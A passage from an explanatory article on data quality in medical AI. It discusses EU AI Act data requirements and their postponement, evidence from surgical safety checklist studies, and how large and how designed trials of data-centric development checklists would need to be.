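The article requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The European Commission's summary omits the qualification and states that datasets must be free of errors. Hardly any hospital dataset meets that requirement, but the summary has no legal force. The article sets no numerical threshold, so somebody will have to judge whether, for example, 5% label noise is acceptable for a given device. Measurements like those in METRIC could help a manufacturer document its case, but they don't determine how much noise is acceptable.

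Developers are allowed to meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so even the Covid-19 mixture of adults and children could look representative in a table of totals. They also have a separate duty to examine biases, which should reveal such a problem if someone makes the right comparison.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) then announced final approval. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The later date covers systems under the EU's medical device and diagnostics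 regulations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

The duties may also move to another law before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device regulations the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that this would in effect move the AI Act's requirements into an annex of those regulations. Manufacturers wanted a single set of rules. According to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of their trade body, MedTech Europe, Parliament supported them during the talks on postponement, but the Council of the EU preferred parallel duties and prevailed. The Council did accept a mechanism for limiting the AI Act where device law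 already has similar requirements.

Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the device proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks and manufacturers have to pay for them, so both sides have a financial interest. Final negotiations between the EU institutions could start around the end of the year, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026). A manufacturer collecting data now for a device it will sell in 2028 would be sensible to record the information Article 10 requires, although it can't be sure which law will contain the duty or how many exemptions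 will apply.

American regulators' main statement on data is the set of good machine learning practice principles that CHARTwatch's developers used to assess themselves. The principles are only guidance, so a manufacturer doesn't break the law merely by departing from one. Three of the ten concern data directly: datasets should represent the intended patients, training and test sets should be independent, and reference answers should come from the best available methods. Another covers monitoring after release and the risks of retraining. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted its own version in January 2025.

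### Deaths before and after a surgical checklist

No published study appears to link using a data-centric checklist to a model's performance in practice or to patient outcomes. This is almost inevitable for DC-Check, given the lack of projects that report using it. CHARTwatch's outcome study didn't test a checklist.

The closest evidence on patient outcomes comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied adoption across a whole province, comparing outcomes at 101 hospitals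 in the three months before and the three months after they adopted such checklists.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Before and after |
| Operations before, after | 3,733, 3,955 | 109,341, 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

In Ontario, the odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). This result is compatible with no benefit or with a reduction of up to a fifth, but not with the near-halving in the earlier study.

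One explanation is that staff in Ontario often didn't use the checklist properly. Hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, doubted those figures in *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the Ontario study. The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered, had local teams to introduce the checklist, and had researchers observing what staff did. Even there, the share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

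The hospitals also differed before they adopted the checklist. In the 2009 study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four sites in lower-income countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in higher-income countries. The smaller drop could have been due to chance. Ontario's hospitals resemble the higher-income group. The 2009 result is based on about 24 fewer deaths, and the study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals may account for some of the drop.

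*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a later trial that handled that last problem better by introducing the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Together, the studies suggest that a surgical checklist can reduce complications when staff actually use it, and that requiring hospitals to have one is much less effective.

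That lesson probably applies to developers too. A manager can require a completed DC-Check form as easily as a province can require surgical checklists, and will get completed forms, but the requirement doesn't ensure that a radiologist and an engineer talk about the comparison scans.

The comparison with surgical checklists is weaker on how a checklist might help patients. Surgeons already had good evidence that some items on their list, such as giving antibiotics shortly before the incision, prevent complications, so the checklist only had to make those steps more common. For many questions on data checklists, nobody has measured how much the recommended step improves a model, let alone a patient's health. Surgical teams can also usually correct an omission within minutes, while a developer who finds that all the healthy patients in a dataset are children may need a new dataset.

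A fault in a model can also affect every patient whose record the model processes, while an omission in the operating room harms only one. A data checklist could therefore be worth having even if it rarely caught anything, but its benefit would then be hard to measure.

### The size of a trial

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.8%, a tenth of the total. With an 80% chance of detecting it and a two-sided significance level of 5%, the number of patients in each arm is

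$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Putting in $p_1=0.020$ and $p_2=0.018$ gives

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.0196+0.0177)}{0.002^2}\approx73{,}000.$$

That would be enough if researchers could assign patients one at a time. But the same model affects everyone in a hospital, so researchers would have to assign whole hospitals. Patients in one hospital tend to have similar outcomes, which multiplies the number of patients needed by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per hospital and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. If $\rho$ is only 0.001 and each hospital contributes 4,000 patients, about a year's admissions to the general medicine service that uses CHARTwatch, the factor is 5. Each arm then needs about 365,000 patients in 92 hospitals. Running the trial for longer helps little,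 because with this value of $\rho$ each arm needs at least 73 hospitals, however many patients each one contributes.

Even this is too optimistic for a development checklist, because it assumes the checklist itself lowers deaths by a tenth. More plausibly, a sound model lowers deaths by that much, and a checklist makes sound models somewhat more common. Suppose 60% of models are sound without the checklist and 80% with it, and the rest have no effect on deaths. Average mortality is then 1.88% without the checklist and 1.84% with it. A trial would need about 1.8 million patients per arm to detect that difference, before allowing for clustering.

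The trial would also need many separate development projects, since the checklist is supposed to change how teams work. If two teams each built one model and installed it in 100 hospitals, the trial would have millions of patients but would in effect compare only two teams.

### Outcomes closer to the data

A more practical trial would measure how many faults teams find in a clinical dataset before declaring a model ready. Researchers could plant faults such as a column in the wrong units, a code entered after discharge, or a set of healthy patients who are all children. If 30% of teams would find a particular fault unaided and 60% would find it with a checklist, the same formula gives about 40 teams per arm. Recruiting 80 teams would be expensive, but several hospitals and universities could do it together.

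The comparison teams should get the same amount of time and a general project form of similar length. Otherwise the checklist might do better only because it made people slow down. The researchers who plant the faults should not choose them from the checklist's examples, and the people who count the faults found shouldn't know which form each team had. Counting how many faults the teams fixed would also be useful, because Boyd's engineers often noticed a problem without planning to do anything about it.

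A second measure is how much performance a model loses on new patients. The 12 Stanford models lost between 0.01 and 0.08 of AUC between development records and live data. If the loss averaged 0.04 without a checklist and 0.02 with one, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between models, a trial would need about 36 models per arm. The trial could measure the loss in a silent deployment, without exposing any patient to a bad prediction.

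However, the loss in performance between development and live data can mislead on its own. For example, a model might have an AUC of 0.97 in development but 0.75 on live data because it used discharge codes. If a team using a checklist removed the codes, the AUC might fall to 0.78 in development and stay at 0.75 on live data. The loss would shrink from 0.22 to 0.03, which would help a hospital decide whether to buy the model, but patients would get no better predictions. A trial should therefore report the loss, performance on live data, calibration and the results for each large subgroup.

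Hospitals could then study patient outcomes that occur often enough to measure. For a retinal screening system, researchers might record how many patients attend their specialist appointment, and for a deterioration model, how soon a doctor sees a flagged patient. Hospitals that already plan to adopt a review process could introduce it in random order, as the Norwegian departments did, so that those using it could be compared with those still waiting.
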